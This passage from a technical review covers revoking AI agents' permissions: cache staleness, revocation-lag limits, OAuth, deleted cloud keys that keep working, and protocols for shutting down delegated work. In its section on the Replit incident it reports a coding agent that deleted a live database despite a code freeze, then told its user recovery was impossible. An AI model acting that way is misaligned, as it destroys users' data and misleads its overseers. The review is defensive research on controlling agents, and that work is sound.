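if (date_modified + cache_time_to_live_period > Date.now())
    ordinary check, which may use the cache
else
    check with HIGHER_CONSISTENCY
```

The condition is true when the document changed within the cache's lifetime, which is when a cached answer is most likely to be wrong. A developer who copied this code and turned on the cache would risk stale answers for recently changed documents and do the extra work of fetching fresh data for the rest.

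Both systems rely on developers to recognise which checks need fresh data. *Consistency model*, from Project Kessel, another open-source project, describes a safer default. Kessel has a separate check, `CheckForUpdate`, for developers to call before changing or deleting something. It always uses fully consistent data and can't be set to accept stale data, although a developer can still call the wrong check.

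### Use with agents

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls Zanzibar and its descendants the state of the art for permissions based on relationships. It recommends them for recording what each person or agent may do in general, and adds another layer to judge delegation while agents run. It adds this layer because these systems work best when relationships are fairly stable, whereas agents may gain and lose permissions with every task.

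OpenFGA's developers have tried to fit such short-lived permissions into the same model. In OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, each task has its own permissions, and an agent starts with none. A lead agent can share its task with a subagent or create a narrower task for it. When a task ends, the application revokes its permissions by deleting its tuples. If caching is on, a default check could still allow an action after the deletion, until the cached answer expires.

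The guide also shows how to limit the number of times a task may call a tool. The calling program supplies the current count, and OpenFGA compares it with the limit. Suppose a task allows two calls and has already used one. If two subagents working on it check at the same moment, each supplies a count of one and passes, so the task makes three calls. Fresher permission data wouldn't prevent this, because the count isn't stored in OpenFGA.

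*Introducing SpiceBox and spicedb-dev* (Schorr and Kim, 2026) describes SpiceBox, a tool that checks every Claude Code tool call before it runs. SpiceBox has SpiceDB built in and keeps the permissions in memory on the developer's own computer, so there are no remote copies that could be out of date. A macOS sandbox and a network filter also block forbidden operations when the agent attempts them, which gives some protection after the first check. However, the sandbox's file permissions are fixed for the session, while the user can extend other permissions partway through.

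The interval after a permission check matters more when a model must then write an answer. AuthZed's *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate* shows how to build an assistant that answers questions from company documents. The assistant retrieves documents, removes those the user may not view and gives the rest to the model. The model cannot influence this check, and if the check returns an error, the assistant treats every document as forbidden.

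In the tutorial's example run, the check took 42 milliseconds and the model then took 2.8 seconds to write its answer. The sample code doesn't choose a freshness setting, so SpiceDB uses `minimize_latency`, and the permission data may be five seconds old. A user could therefore receive an answer based on a document almost eight seconds after losing access to it. The sample code doesn't send ZedTokens either, so the answer could include text that someone added after removing the user's access.

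A company may accept a single permission check against data that is eight seconds old, but an agent can keep what it has read for much longer. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that Zanzibar's model doesn't by itself handle permissions that change during a long task. If an agent summarises a document in the morning and its user loses access at noon, the summary may still be in the agent's context in the afternoon. The software could detect the change by checking access to the original again, but only if it had recorded which documents the summary came from.

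Some of the largest deployments also check copies of permissions from other companies' services. OpenAI uses AuthZed's hosted service for the apps that connect ChatGPT to business files, and AuthZed reports that the system has processed over 37 billion documents. The system copies permissions from outside services such as Google Drive and Box. A ZedToken can order only the changes that have reached SpiceDB. If Alice removes Bob in Google Drive and the removal hasn't reached SpiceDB, even a `fully_consistent` check will still find Bob on the access list.

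## How many actions a revoked credential still allows

Zanzibar looks up permissions for every check, though the copy it reads may be a few seconds old. Many services accept any genuine token until it expires without looking up permissions, even after an administrator disables the account behind it (API Evangelist, 2026).

At human speed, the delay often does little harm. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, estimates that a person could make about 60 unauthorised requests in a minute, while a fast agent could make thousands. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, derives limits on the number of such requests for four ways of revoking a credential.

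### Credentials as cached copies

Processors with several cores face a similar problem. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache, because main memory is slow. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become wrong, and the hardware has to mark them as invalid. Parakhin treats a credential as a cached copy of a permission, and a revocation as a change to the original. The mapping uses MESI, a standard hardware protocol named after the four states a cached copy can be in:

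| State | In a processor | In Parakhin's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified | The core has changed its copy | The agent may delegate its authority |
| Exclusive | Only this core has a copy | Only this agent holds the credential |
| Shared | Several cores have copies | Several agents hold the same role |
| Invalid | The core must fetch the value again | The agent must ask for a new credential |

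The analogy is useful because it treats revocation as a message that takes time to arrive. Parakhin argues that models with instantaneous revocation underestimate the damage because they omit the unauthorised actions taken before the message arrives.

The analogy between agents and caches under MESI, a cache-coherence protocol, has several limits. Caches share physical wiring and always follow the protocol, whereas an agent may be offline or under an attacker's control. Credentials can also expire or run out, which has no equivalent in MESI. Parakhin also notes that revoking a credential doesn't erase what the agent has already read with it.

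### Deriving the four limits

Suppose an agent performs v actions per tick (the unit of time in Parakhin's simulator) and messages take d ticks to arrive. The owner then revokes the agent's credential.

With immediate notice, the authority that issued the credential notifies the agent as soon as it revokes the credential. The agent can still perform v × d actions before the notice arrives, where v is the agent's rate of actions and d is the time the notice takes to reach it.

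With periodic checking, the agent checks with the authority every c ticks that the credential is still valid. In the worst case, it checks just before the revocation, then keeps working for c ticks until the next check and another d ticks until the answer arrives.

When a credential has a fixed lifetime of L ticks, the agent doesn't check with the authority whether it is still valid. If the authority issued the credential just before revoking it, the agent can keep using it for almost L ticks after the revocation.

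A credential with an operation limit allows n actions, after which the agent has to get a new one. If the owner revokes the credential after the agent has used k actions, the agent can still take the remaining n − k, but the authority then refuses to renew the credential. The number of unauthorised actions can't exceed n, however fast the agent works.

Parakhin simulated all four with a sales agent that performs 100 operations per tick:

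| Strategy | Limit | With the simulated values | Unauthorised operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate notice | v × d | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Periodic checking | v × (d + c) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Fixed lifetime | v × L | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Operation limit | n | 50 | 50 |

These results follow almost entirely from the chosen values. The agent worked at a constant speed and lost its permission at the start, so each strategy gave the same total in all ten runs. The results confirm that the simulator follows the formulas, but they aren't evidence about real systems. The figure for periodic checking assumes a message delay of one tick, but the scenario's settings give five, which would make the figure 2,800.

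Parakhin's main result is the 120-fold drop in unauthorised operations, from 6,000 to 50. A fixed lifetime of half a tick would also have allowed only 50. With the operation limit, the agent must renew its credential 120 times as often, because the 6,000 operations it performs in 60 ticks need 120 credentials instead of the one needed with a 60-tick lifetime.

Parakhin puts the overhead of renewal at 2%, because one operation in 50 requires contact with the authority. That is a share of operations, and the share of time can be much larger. At 100 operations per tick, the agent uses up its 50 operations in half a tick. If it then waits one tick for a new credential, the renewal time Parakhin assumes, it is waiting two thirds of the time. It could avoid this by renewing before its operations run out.

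### When an operation limit helps

The main advantage of an operation limit is that nobody has to predict how fast the agent will work. If the sales agent ran ten times as fast, a lifetime of half a tick would allow 500 unauthorised operations, but a limit of 50 would still allow 50.

An operation limit may lose its advantage over a short credential lifetime when an agent runs the model before each action. Lilienthal and Hong measured one call every 1.70 seconds in Slack. At that pace, an agent makes about 35 calls in a minute, so a one-minute lifetime is stricter than a limit of 50 operations. The operation limit matters more when the agent requests many calls at once or writes a script that processes thousands of customer records without running the model again.

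A slow agent can also keep a revoked credential for a long time. With one action an hour, 50 operations last more than two days. Giving each credential both limits solves this, because the agent then has to stop at whichever comes first:

```
unauthorised actions ≤ min(n, v × L)
```

Parakhin's other two scenarios show how much the ranking depends on the settings. In one, a bank revokes the authority of a compromised payment agent and the agents it has delegated to, all of which work slowly. On average, the operation limit allowed 32.3 unauthorised operations, the fixed lifetime allowed 29.9, and immediate notice allowed 14.9.

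In the other scenario, a monitoring system revokes an agent's credentials after a burst of unusual activity. The operation limit allowed 16 unauthorised operations. The fixed lifetime allowed about 2,951, but it was set to 3,000 ticks in a simulation that ran for only 300, so no credential could expire. Periodic checking allowed 10.8 operations and immediate notice allowed 108, because the agent's next check came about two ticks after the revocation, while the notice took ten ticks to arrive.

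The operation limit also needs a reliable counter. In Parakhin's pseudocode, the agent counts its own remaining operations, which would not restrain an agent that an attacker controls. The enforcing service can keep the count instead, but it then has to update a stored number with every action. If the service runs on several servers with separate counters, an agent can use the full allowance at each one. But a counter at the service keeps working even when the service can't reach the authority to find out about the revocation.

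### Forty instances with fifty operations each

Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately. If a company runs 40 instances of an agent and gives each one a credential for 50 operations, they can perform

```
40 × 50 = 2,000
```

operations after the company has revoked its permission. An instance with separate credentials for email, files and payments gets an allowance for each. Parakhin acknowledges that the total can vary when several agents hold separate credentials, but the headline comparison of 6,000 with 50 involves a single agent.

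The other strategies have the same weakness, since 40 instances also perform 40 times as many actions per second. If each instance makes one call every 1.70 seconds, 40 instances with one-minute credentials could make about 1,400 calls. In this example, the fixed lifetime again allows fewer unauthorised actions than the operation limit.

To keep the total within 50, the company could limit each of the 40 credentials to one action. Every instance would then have to contact the authority before each action. A shared allowance of 50 would let busy instances use more than idle ones, but they would all have to draw on the same counter.

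Capping the number of actions also doesn't cap how much harm they do. Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the allowance. If an agent can delete a database or transfer a company's savings, even an allowance of one operation may be too high.

### Leases

Distributed file systems faced the same choice in the 1980s, between checking with a central server every time and trusting a local copy for a while. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a compromise that many systems have since adopted. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy of some data for a limited time, during which the server will not change the data without the computer's approval.

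In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation obtains a ten-second lease on a program file. If it opens the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without asking the server. When someone installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval, and each one that approves discards its copy. If the server can't reach a leaseholder, it waits for that lease to run out and grants no new leases on the file in the meantime. Gray and Cheriton apply the same rule to permission data, because a workstation needs that data to open a file.

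Parakhin also calls the fixed-lifetime strategy a lease, but in that model the authority records the revocation at once while the agent goes on using its credential. With a lease in the original sense, the change would wait until every holder had given up its copy or run out of time. An unresponsive agent could still act for just as long, but the system would tell the owner that the permission was gone only when nobody could still use it.

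Like Santos-Grueiro's reservations, this guarantee depends on accurate clocks. After a crash, a server must still honour the leases it granted earlier. The simplest way to do this is to record the longest lease it has granted and delay all changes for that long after restarting.

### Checking every use

Under the strictest option, the enforcing service checks for a revocation with every action. If that check is atomic with the action, the number of instances doesn't matter, because the service refuses all 40 once the revocation commits.

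Gray and Cheriton calculated how much work such checks create. Let R be the number of times per second that a client uses the data, and t the length of its lease in seconds. For data that only one client uses, the number of checks, as a share of the number without leases, is roughly

```
1 / (1 + R × t)
```

The measurements came from a workstation that made 0.864 reads per second while recompiling a file server. A ten-second lease cut the traffic from checks to about 10% of its original level. Since checks had made up 30% of the server's traffic, total traffic fell by 27%.

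A faster client can skip the same share of checks with a much shorter lease. With a one-second lease, an agent that makes 100 requests per second needs a permission check for only about 1% of them. It could still perform up to 100 actions in that second after its owner tried to revoke the permission.

Checking every request may be practical for a company with a few dozen agents. Forty instances that each make 100 requests per second would need 4,000 checks per second, about a third of what Khan's SoundGate handled. At a larger scale, the load can become a problem. The prototype of the Andrew file system checked with the server whenever a program opened a file, which overloaded the server as the system grew. Its designers then had the server notify clients of changes instead. A client that missed a notice could keep using old data, so clients also checked with the server every ten minutes.

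Checking the revocation record can also reduce availability. When the enforcing service can't reach the record, it must either refuse every request or allow some that the owner has forbidden. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tends to favour availability. Its disaster recovery guidance says customers can request new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours, but warns that these might not reflect recent permission changes.

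OpenAI chose to refuse requests in a system it announced in November 2026 for stopping its own research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
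2. The job makes its next request for model output.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service recovers. The 35 seconds come from a cache in the authorisation step. The software checks every request, but it may check against an old answer and let a job through. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop.

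At one tool call every 1.70 seconds, an agent could make about 20 calls in 35 seconds, and 40 instances could make about 800. The actual number could be higher, because the 35 seconds apply only to the model's output, and a script the agent has already started could keep sending requests without the model. Stopping those requests would also require revoking the credentials the script uses.

### What the OAuth standards promise

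Many agents get their credentials through OAuth, a set of standards that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the application sends to the service it is accessing. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a way for an application to tell the authorisation server to revoke a token. In a late draft of that standard, Lodderstedt writes that the token becomes invalid immediately, but allows for a delay before every server has received the revocation. Lodderstedt asks developers to minimise this delay but sets no maximum. A server's confirmation that it has processed the request therefore doesn't mean that every service will now refuse the token.

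Revoking one token can also leave others in use. Under the draft, a server that supports revoking access tokens should also invalidate those from the same grant when an application revokes its refresh token. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens and makes the user log in again before the server issues new ones. This would suit an owner running 40 instances who might not know how many tokens the instances hold. The proposal is not yet a standard, and its February 2026 version expired in August.

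Two other standards cover how the service detects that a token has been revoked. With token introspection, the service asks the authorisation server whether a token is still active. It can check on every use, but if it stores the answer for a minute, an agent can use a revoked token for up to that minute. With continuous access evaluation, the identity provider sends the service a message when something important changes, such as an administrator ending a user's session. This is a form of immediate notice, so the delay depends on how quickly the message arrives and the service acts on it.

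None of these standards sets a maximum number of actions. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard based on OAuth, has proposed credentials with a limited number of uses. Parakhin's operation limit builds on that idea. In a 2025 report that Parakhin quotes, the foundation calls revocation "largely unsolved" where an agent can make a narrower token for another agent without contacting the issuer. The issuer may not know that the new token exists, so it may not know whom to notify when it revokes access.

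### How long deleted cloud keys keep working

Delays in real systems can be much longer than a few seconds. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, published in May 2026 by Leon of the security company Aikido, reports measurements for one of the most common types of cloud credential. Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. In ten trials, the deleted key kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

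Other types of key stopped working much sooner:

| Credential | Time it still worked after deletion |
| --- | --- |
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of API key for Google's Gemini models | about 1 minute |
| Google service account key | about 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | about 4 seconds |

Leon takes the AWS figure from earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae. As Leon points out, Google runs all three of its key types at a similar scale, so scale alone can't explain a 23-minute delay.

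Some servers kept accepting the deleted keys after others had begun to reject them. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon also sent requests from three regions in parallel. Over the whole period, about 49% of requests from the eastern United States and from western Europe succeeded, and 22% of those from South-East Asia. An owner who tests a deleted key once and gets an error can't conclude that it has stopped working everywhere, because the next request may reach a server that still accepts it.

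As a rough estimate, an agent sending four requests per second with a deleted key would make 3,840 attempts in 16 minutes. If about half of them succeeded, as in the American and European tests, around 1,900 requests would go through. The owner, however, sees a message on Google's deletion screen that the key can no longer be used.

Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix" and, by Leon's account, considers the delay a known property of the system. Leon advises key owners to assume that a deleted key will work for another 30 minutes and to watch for requests that use it. The measurements may understate the delay, since Leon limited the number of requests and an attacker would not have to.

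Even a short delay can give someone time to undo a revocation. Agavriloae showed that someone could use a deleted AWS key to create new credentials within four seconds of its deletion. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes how an attacker who notices that their permissions have been reduced can restore them before the change spreads. Parakhin's formulas count only the actions performed with the original credential. If one of those actions creates a new credential, the agent can keep acting after the old one stops working. An agent that can create credentials or change permissions therefore needs its credential checked at least every time it does either.

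### The Replit database deletion

Parakhin cites one real incident as an example of revocation lag. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred all changes, and according to Fortune (2025) he had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

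The reports don't support Parakhin's reading, since none of them mentions a revoked or expired credential. Oso's *Setting Permissions for AI Agents* (2025), the source Parakhin cites, attributes the deletion to access that was too broad. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, give the same cause: "the freeze was words; the credentials were real". One credential worked for both the test database and the live one.

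Lemkin had withdrawn a permission in a looser sense, since the agent was allowed to make changes before the freeze but not after it. But he could give the instruction only to the model, and no other part of the system could enforce it. He wrote afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze and that the agent broke this one again seconds later, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The delay between his instruction and its enforcement had no upper limit, so the formulas for revocation lag don't apply.

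A limit of 50 operations would not have saved the database either, because the lecture slides show the agent deleting the records with a single command, and its credential still worked at the time. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and announcing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both measures restrict what the agent can reach, so they work even if nobody revokes its credential in time.

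## Revoking authority that has been passed on to other agents

Zhou and Zhang point out that when one agent delegates to another, the second can keep working after the first has changed its plan. By then the second agent may have its own credential, a queued job or a subagent. An owner who withdraws the original grant has to stop everything that depends on it, without stopping work that somebody else has also authorised.

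### Revocable references

Operating-system researchers met this problem decades ago in capability systems. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a file, and whoever holds the reference may use the object. A program can delegate access by passing on a copy. Revoking access is harder because the owner doesn't know how many copies exist or who has them.

David Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, solved this with a level of indirection. The owner gives out a reference to an intermediate object, which in turn points to the file. Every use goes through the intermediate object, so the owner can disable all the copies by erasing one pointer. Programmers later built the same device in ordinary code, and Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) calls it a caretaker:

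```
make_caretaker(target):
    forward(request):  if target is set, pass the request to it
                       otherwise refuse
    revoke():          clear target
```

The owner gives `forward` to an agent and keeps `revoke`. If the agent shares `forward` with ten subagents, one call to `revoke` stops all eleven, even if the owner never knew about the subagents. To be able to stop a single subagent, the agent can give it a second caretaker placed in front of the first.

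A caretaker can't take back data that an agent has already read or recall a request that the caretaker has already forwarded. It also controls only what passes through it. If an agent asks for a folder's contents and receives direct references to the files, it can still use the files after losing access to the folder, unless the caretaker wraps everything it returns. An agent that got a separate reference from another source also keeps that access, which may be what that source intended.

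Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Revocations—A Classification* (2001), set out the choices for systems in which users can pass permissions on. They describe three independent choices, which give eight kinds of revocation:

| Choice | Weaker form | Stronger form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propagation | Only the named recipient loses the permission | Everyone who got it through that recipient loses it too |
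| Dominance | The recipient keeps the same permission if others also granted it | The revoker also cancels grants from people whose own permission came from the revoker |
| Resilience | The system deletes the permission, and someone can grant it again | The system records a prohibition that overrides other grants |

These choices determine who holds a permission after a revocation. Even the strongest combination changes only the permission records, so a job that an agent queued an hour earlier may still run.

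### A cancelled task that still takes effect

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a shutdown that looks complete but leaves such a job behind. Suppose an events team authorises an agent to arrange a conference. The agent puts 40 hotel rooms on hold and queues a message asking a booking worker at another company to confirm them. The team then withdraws its grant:

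1. The software in charge of the shutdown asks for the task to stop and receives a successful cancellation reply.
2. It revokes the agent's token.
3. It sees the agent's process exit.
4. The booking worker takes the message from the queue and confirms the rooms.

The software had three accurate signs that the agent had stopped, but none of them showed the status of the message. The queue had accepted the message before the shutdown began, and the worker didn't need the agent's token to act on it.

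The team could shut down the worker as well, but the worker may also be making bookings for the sales team under an independent grant. If it keeps running, it might use the sales team's permission to confirm the conference rooms. Zhu and Wang call this laundering authority through a shared worker. A correct shutdown has to end the conference booking while letting the worker continue its sales bookings.

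### What the agent protocols promise about cancellation

The cancellation reply in this example may come through one of two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Neither guarantees that cancelled work stops.

When a client cancels an ordinary MCP request, the server should stop the work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it cannot stop. Over the web, the server must treat a lost connection as a cancellation. The client should ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation.

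The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles longer jobs through its *Tasks* extension, which came with the July 2026 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol. Under the extension's draft, a server has to acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task may still finish normally. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, without checking what happened. A client can therefore follow these rules and still delete its records of a payment that goes through despite being cancelled.

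A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026 according to the Agentic AI Foundation, requires a server to try to cancel a task, but not to succeed. The server returns the task's updated status, or an error if it can't cancel at that stage, so the caller gets more information than from MCP's empty acknowledgement. However, the documentation for Agno, a framework that supports A2A, warns in *Cancel Agent Task* that a "canceled" status does not prove that an active worker has stopped.

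The protocols don't provide evidence that a grant can cause no further effects, which is reasonable because a server can't recall a payment that a bank has already accepted. An owner who needs that evidence has to get it somewhere else.

### How to close down one grant

Zhu and Wang's protocol collects this evidence and issues a certificate of "root-scoped quiescence", which means that the original grant (the root) can no longer cause any new effect at the services the certificate covers. Work under other grants may continue.

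The protocol has six steps:

1. Advance the epoch. A central ledger moves the events team's grant from, say, epoch 7 to epoch 8 in one durable step. In the same step it fixes the list of services and queues to check, and the list of messages that agents have already sent under epoch 7.
2. Stop new delegation. The issuer refuses to create, extend or pass on any permission under epoch 7. Agents that already hold one can still use it.
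3. Fence every service. Each service starts refusing requests that rely on epoch 7.
4. Account for messages in transit. Every message on the list needs a final outcome.
5. Rebind shared work. A job that another grant also covers may continue under that grant.
6. Report the result, which is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The fences take effect at different times, so the hotel may confirm a room after the ledger has moved to epoch 8 but before its own fence is in place. The hotel's log places every request either before or after the fence. The hotel refuses later requests and issues a signed receipt for each earlier one, naming its exact effect. Each service orders only its own events, so nobody has to compare clocks between companies, as Santos-Grueiro's reservations require. The revocation lag lasts until the slowest service has installed its fence. A certificate accounts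 for the effects in that interval but doesn't reverse them.

The accounting for messages prevents a mistake that separate checks would miss. The agent's server may find its outgoing queue empty just after sending a message, and the hotel may find its incoming queue empty just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, yet the message is still on its way. The protocol therefore requires

```
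messages sent under the old epoch
    = messages with exactly one final outcome
```

A message can end in three ways: a service accepts it as a job and then accounts for that job, a fence rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The protocol matches messages by their identifiers rather than just comparing totals, because the totals could agree even if the network had lost one message and delivered another twice.

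For shared work, the protocol records every minimal set of grants that would be enough to authorise a job, and which of those sets the job currently relies on:

| Sufficient sets of grants | When the events team withdraws |
| --- | --- |
| {events} | The job has to end |
| {events} or {sales} | The job can continue if it moves to the sales grant |
| {events, sales} | The job has to end, because it needed both grants |

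Moving a job to another grant requires a new authorisation decision. The system replaces the recorded grant and issues a receipt in one atomic step, without changing the operation or its permitted effects. Jobs the worker has delegated to other agents don't move automatically. In the hotel example, the sales team never approved the conference, so the worker has to drop the confirmation. The worker's sales bookings aren't affected because they never relied on the events grant.

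### When the answer is "indeterminate"

The result is "quiescent" only if every service on the list has its fence and has accounted for its jobs, and every message has an outcome. If the evidence shows that anything is still open, such as a job or an undelivered message, the result is "not quiescent". Otherwise, missing, outdated or contradictory evidence makes it "indeterminate".

Only a "quiescent" result produces a certificate. A timeout, exhausted retries or an agent's report that it has stopped does not turn an indeterminate result into a success.

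Some services can never contribute to a certificate. Suppose the hotel's system has no way to list pending jobs, no fence and no enforced expiry. Until midnight, a system with nothing left to run looks the same from outside as one with a delayed job that will confirm the rooms at midnight, so any method of judging the evidence must give the same answer for both. Answering "quiescent" would be wrong if the delayed job exists, while never giving that answer would leave a completed shutdown uncertified. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only safe answer is "indeterminate".

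A server that only acknowledges cancellations, as MCP allows, falls into this group. Until more services offer fences and complete records, many shutdowns that cross company boundaries would probably end as indeterminate, but the owner would still know which service to contact or cut off.

### Seventeen scripted shutdowns

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 scripted cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway:

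| Action taken besides cancelling | Late effects accepted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 of 2 |
| Advanced the epoch | 1 of 1 |
| Advanced the epoch and fenced the service | 0 of 2 |
| The same, then reloaded the ledger after a restart | 0 of 1 |
| The same, with a request from a process that had opened the ledger before the shutdown | 0 of 1 |

Advancing the epoch stopped new delegation but did not affect the job already under way. The fence caused the difference in outcomes, since those runs were otherwise the same.

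All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. The two with missing evidence were indeterminate. A job with independent support continued under its other grant. In another case, the service accepted two effects before its fence was in place, and the system issued a certificate only after both effects had receipts.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 altered records. Zhu and Wang had recomputed the hashes (digital fingerprints that expose tampering) after each alteration, so the checker could detect the changes only from events that broke the rules. In one altered record, an agent sent a message after the ledger had fixed its list of messages.

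These results show that the program follows the protocol in the cases its designers chose. The tests used entries in a local ledger instead of live providers, the effects were harmless records, and nothing crossed a network. So the tests can't show how long a shutdown would take across several companies, or how often it would end without a certificate.

Zhu and Wang support their claims about many services with proofs that assume the list of services is complete and that each service reports honestly and enforces its fence. If the agent had also contacted a second hotel missing from the list, a certificate could be issued while that hotel still held a live job. If a listed service stays unreachable, the certificate is never issued.

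### Withdrawing one delegation

Sometimes an owner wants to keep a grant but withdraw a single delegation within it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set out which agents should then lose their authority. They draw each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent stays authorised as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from an original grant:

```
agents that lose authority = agents with a chain before the withdrawal
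                             minus agents with a chain after it
```

Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both give the same permission to a customer-records agent, which passes it on to an email agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, the records agent and the email agent should both keep their access, because the billing agent's delegation still stands. A system that revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would cut off both agents.

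The opposite error occurs when delegation crosses company boundaries. Suppose the scheduling agent was the only source of the permission, and the email agent belongs to another company. Both agents below it should then lose access, but a system that searches only its own company's records would revoke the records agent's access and miss the email agent.

Withdrawing several delegations together can also cause errors. The records agent keeps its authority if only the scheduling agent or only the billing agent withdraws its delegation, but should lose it if both do. Software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results would revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this method on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in randomly generated graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

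A race condition can cause the same mistake. If the two agents withdraw their delegations at the same time, each may check while the other's is still in place and leave the records agent with its access. The system has to process the withdrawals in order, or recalculate access from the full set once both are recorded.

Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from several others. They then simulated 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another source of authority. VERA always kept the shared agent running, while revoking everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation always stopped it. Both results follow from how the two methods are defined, and the 320 cases include many repeats of the same few workflows, so they don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

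A set of 28 public LangGraph applications provides some evidence that sharing is common. Of the 47 workflow graphs drawn from them, 31 had at least one step that could follow from several others. But the arrows in those graphs show the order of work, so two routes to a step don't necessarily carry two independent permissions.

VERA also lets a service at another company check a revocation without asking a central authority. Each agent's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so a revoker can't make an agent appear to have lost its authority by leaving out a delegation that is still valid. In a graph of 2,000 agents, working out which agents lose authority took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took about 0.46 seconds. A service does this once for each batch of revocations, so the work doesn't slow down every tool call.

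The check only accounts for revocations that have reached the service, and Liu and colleagues leave delivering them to other systems. They also treat any one chain as sufficient, so a permission that needs two approvals would require a different rule. Zhu and Wang's sets of grants cover that case.

The larger difference concerns work already in progress. When the scheduling agent withdraws, VERA correctly keeps the records agent authorised through the billing agent. But the records agent may still have a job from the scheduling agent in its queue, and VERA has no step that ends that job or moves it to the billing agent's authority. A company could use VERA to decide which agents keep their permission, and Zhu and Wang's protocol to stop old jobs from running under that permission.

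### Access that outlasts its purpose

These methods start when someone withdraws a permission, but often nobody does because the agent has moved on to something else. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes an example in OpenAI's Codex. When a user gives lasting approval to a type of command, Codex saves the beginning of that command in a rule file shared by all the user's sessions. The rule doesn't record the project, the task or the reason, so a later session in another project can run a matching command without asking. Some users will want this, but others may have had only the first project in mind.

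*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes limiting access to the part of the task that needs it. A monitor called PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools. A written task contract lists the files the agent may use from the start, the ones it may request later, and the events that end each temporary permission.

In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and carry it through to `serialization.py`:

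1. The agent starts with access to `api.py` and its tests.
2. It asks for `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and the permitted operations.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

The handle works like Redell's intermediate object, except that an event in the task cancels it automatically. The event must come from a trusted source, such as a test run that PORTICO itself started. If the model writes that it has finished, that does not end or extend the permission.

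Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same points but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs of a test in which the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. PORTICO refused the reread in every run, while the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases covering file writes, changes to a code repository and network requests, PORTICO blocked all the late effects and the other version blocked none. The late attempts were built into the tests to check the mechanism, so the results don't measure how often agents misuse old access.

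PORTICO also removes cancelled handles from the options shown to the model. It isn't clear that hiding them helps more than just refusing requests to use them. On one set of tasks, the agent made 67 forbidden requests with the handles hidden and 84 when shown a broader range of options. On another set, it made 48 with the handles hidden and 39 with the broader range. PORTICO's checks blocked all of these requests.

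Ending access early can keep agents from finishing their tasks. Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open coding model, completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. It stayed within the task's limits in every PORTICO run, compared with 92% of runs with the fixed list. In another 42 combinations of task and model, agents succeeded in 31 under PORTICO and in all 42 under a version that never cancelled permissions. Some contracts ended access too soon or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some models didn't ask for it again.

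Santos-Grueiro's experiments handled one request at a time. With several agents running, another agent's edit to `serialization.py` could still be pending when the tests pass, so PORTICO would have to check the handle again immediately before the write.

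## Parallel workers overspending a shared budget

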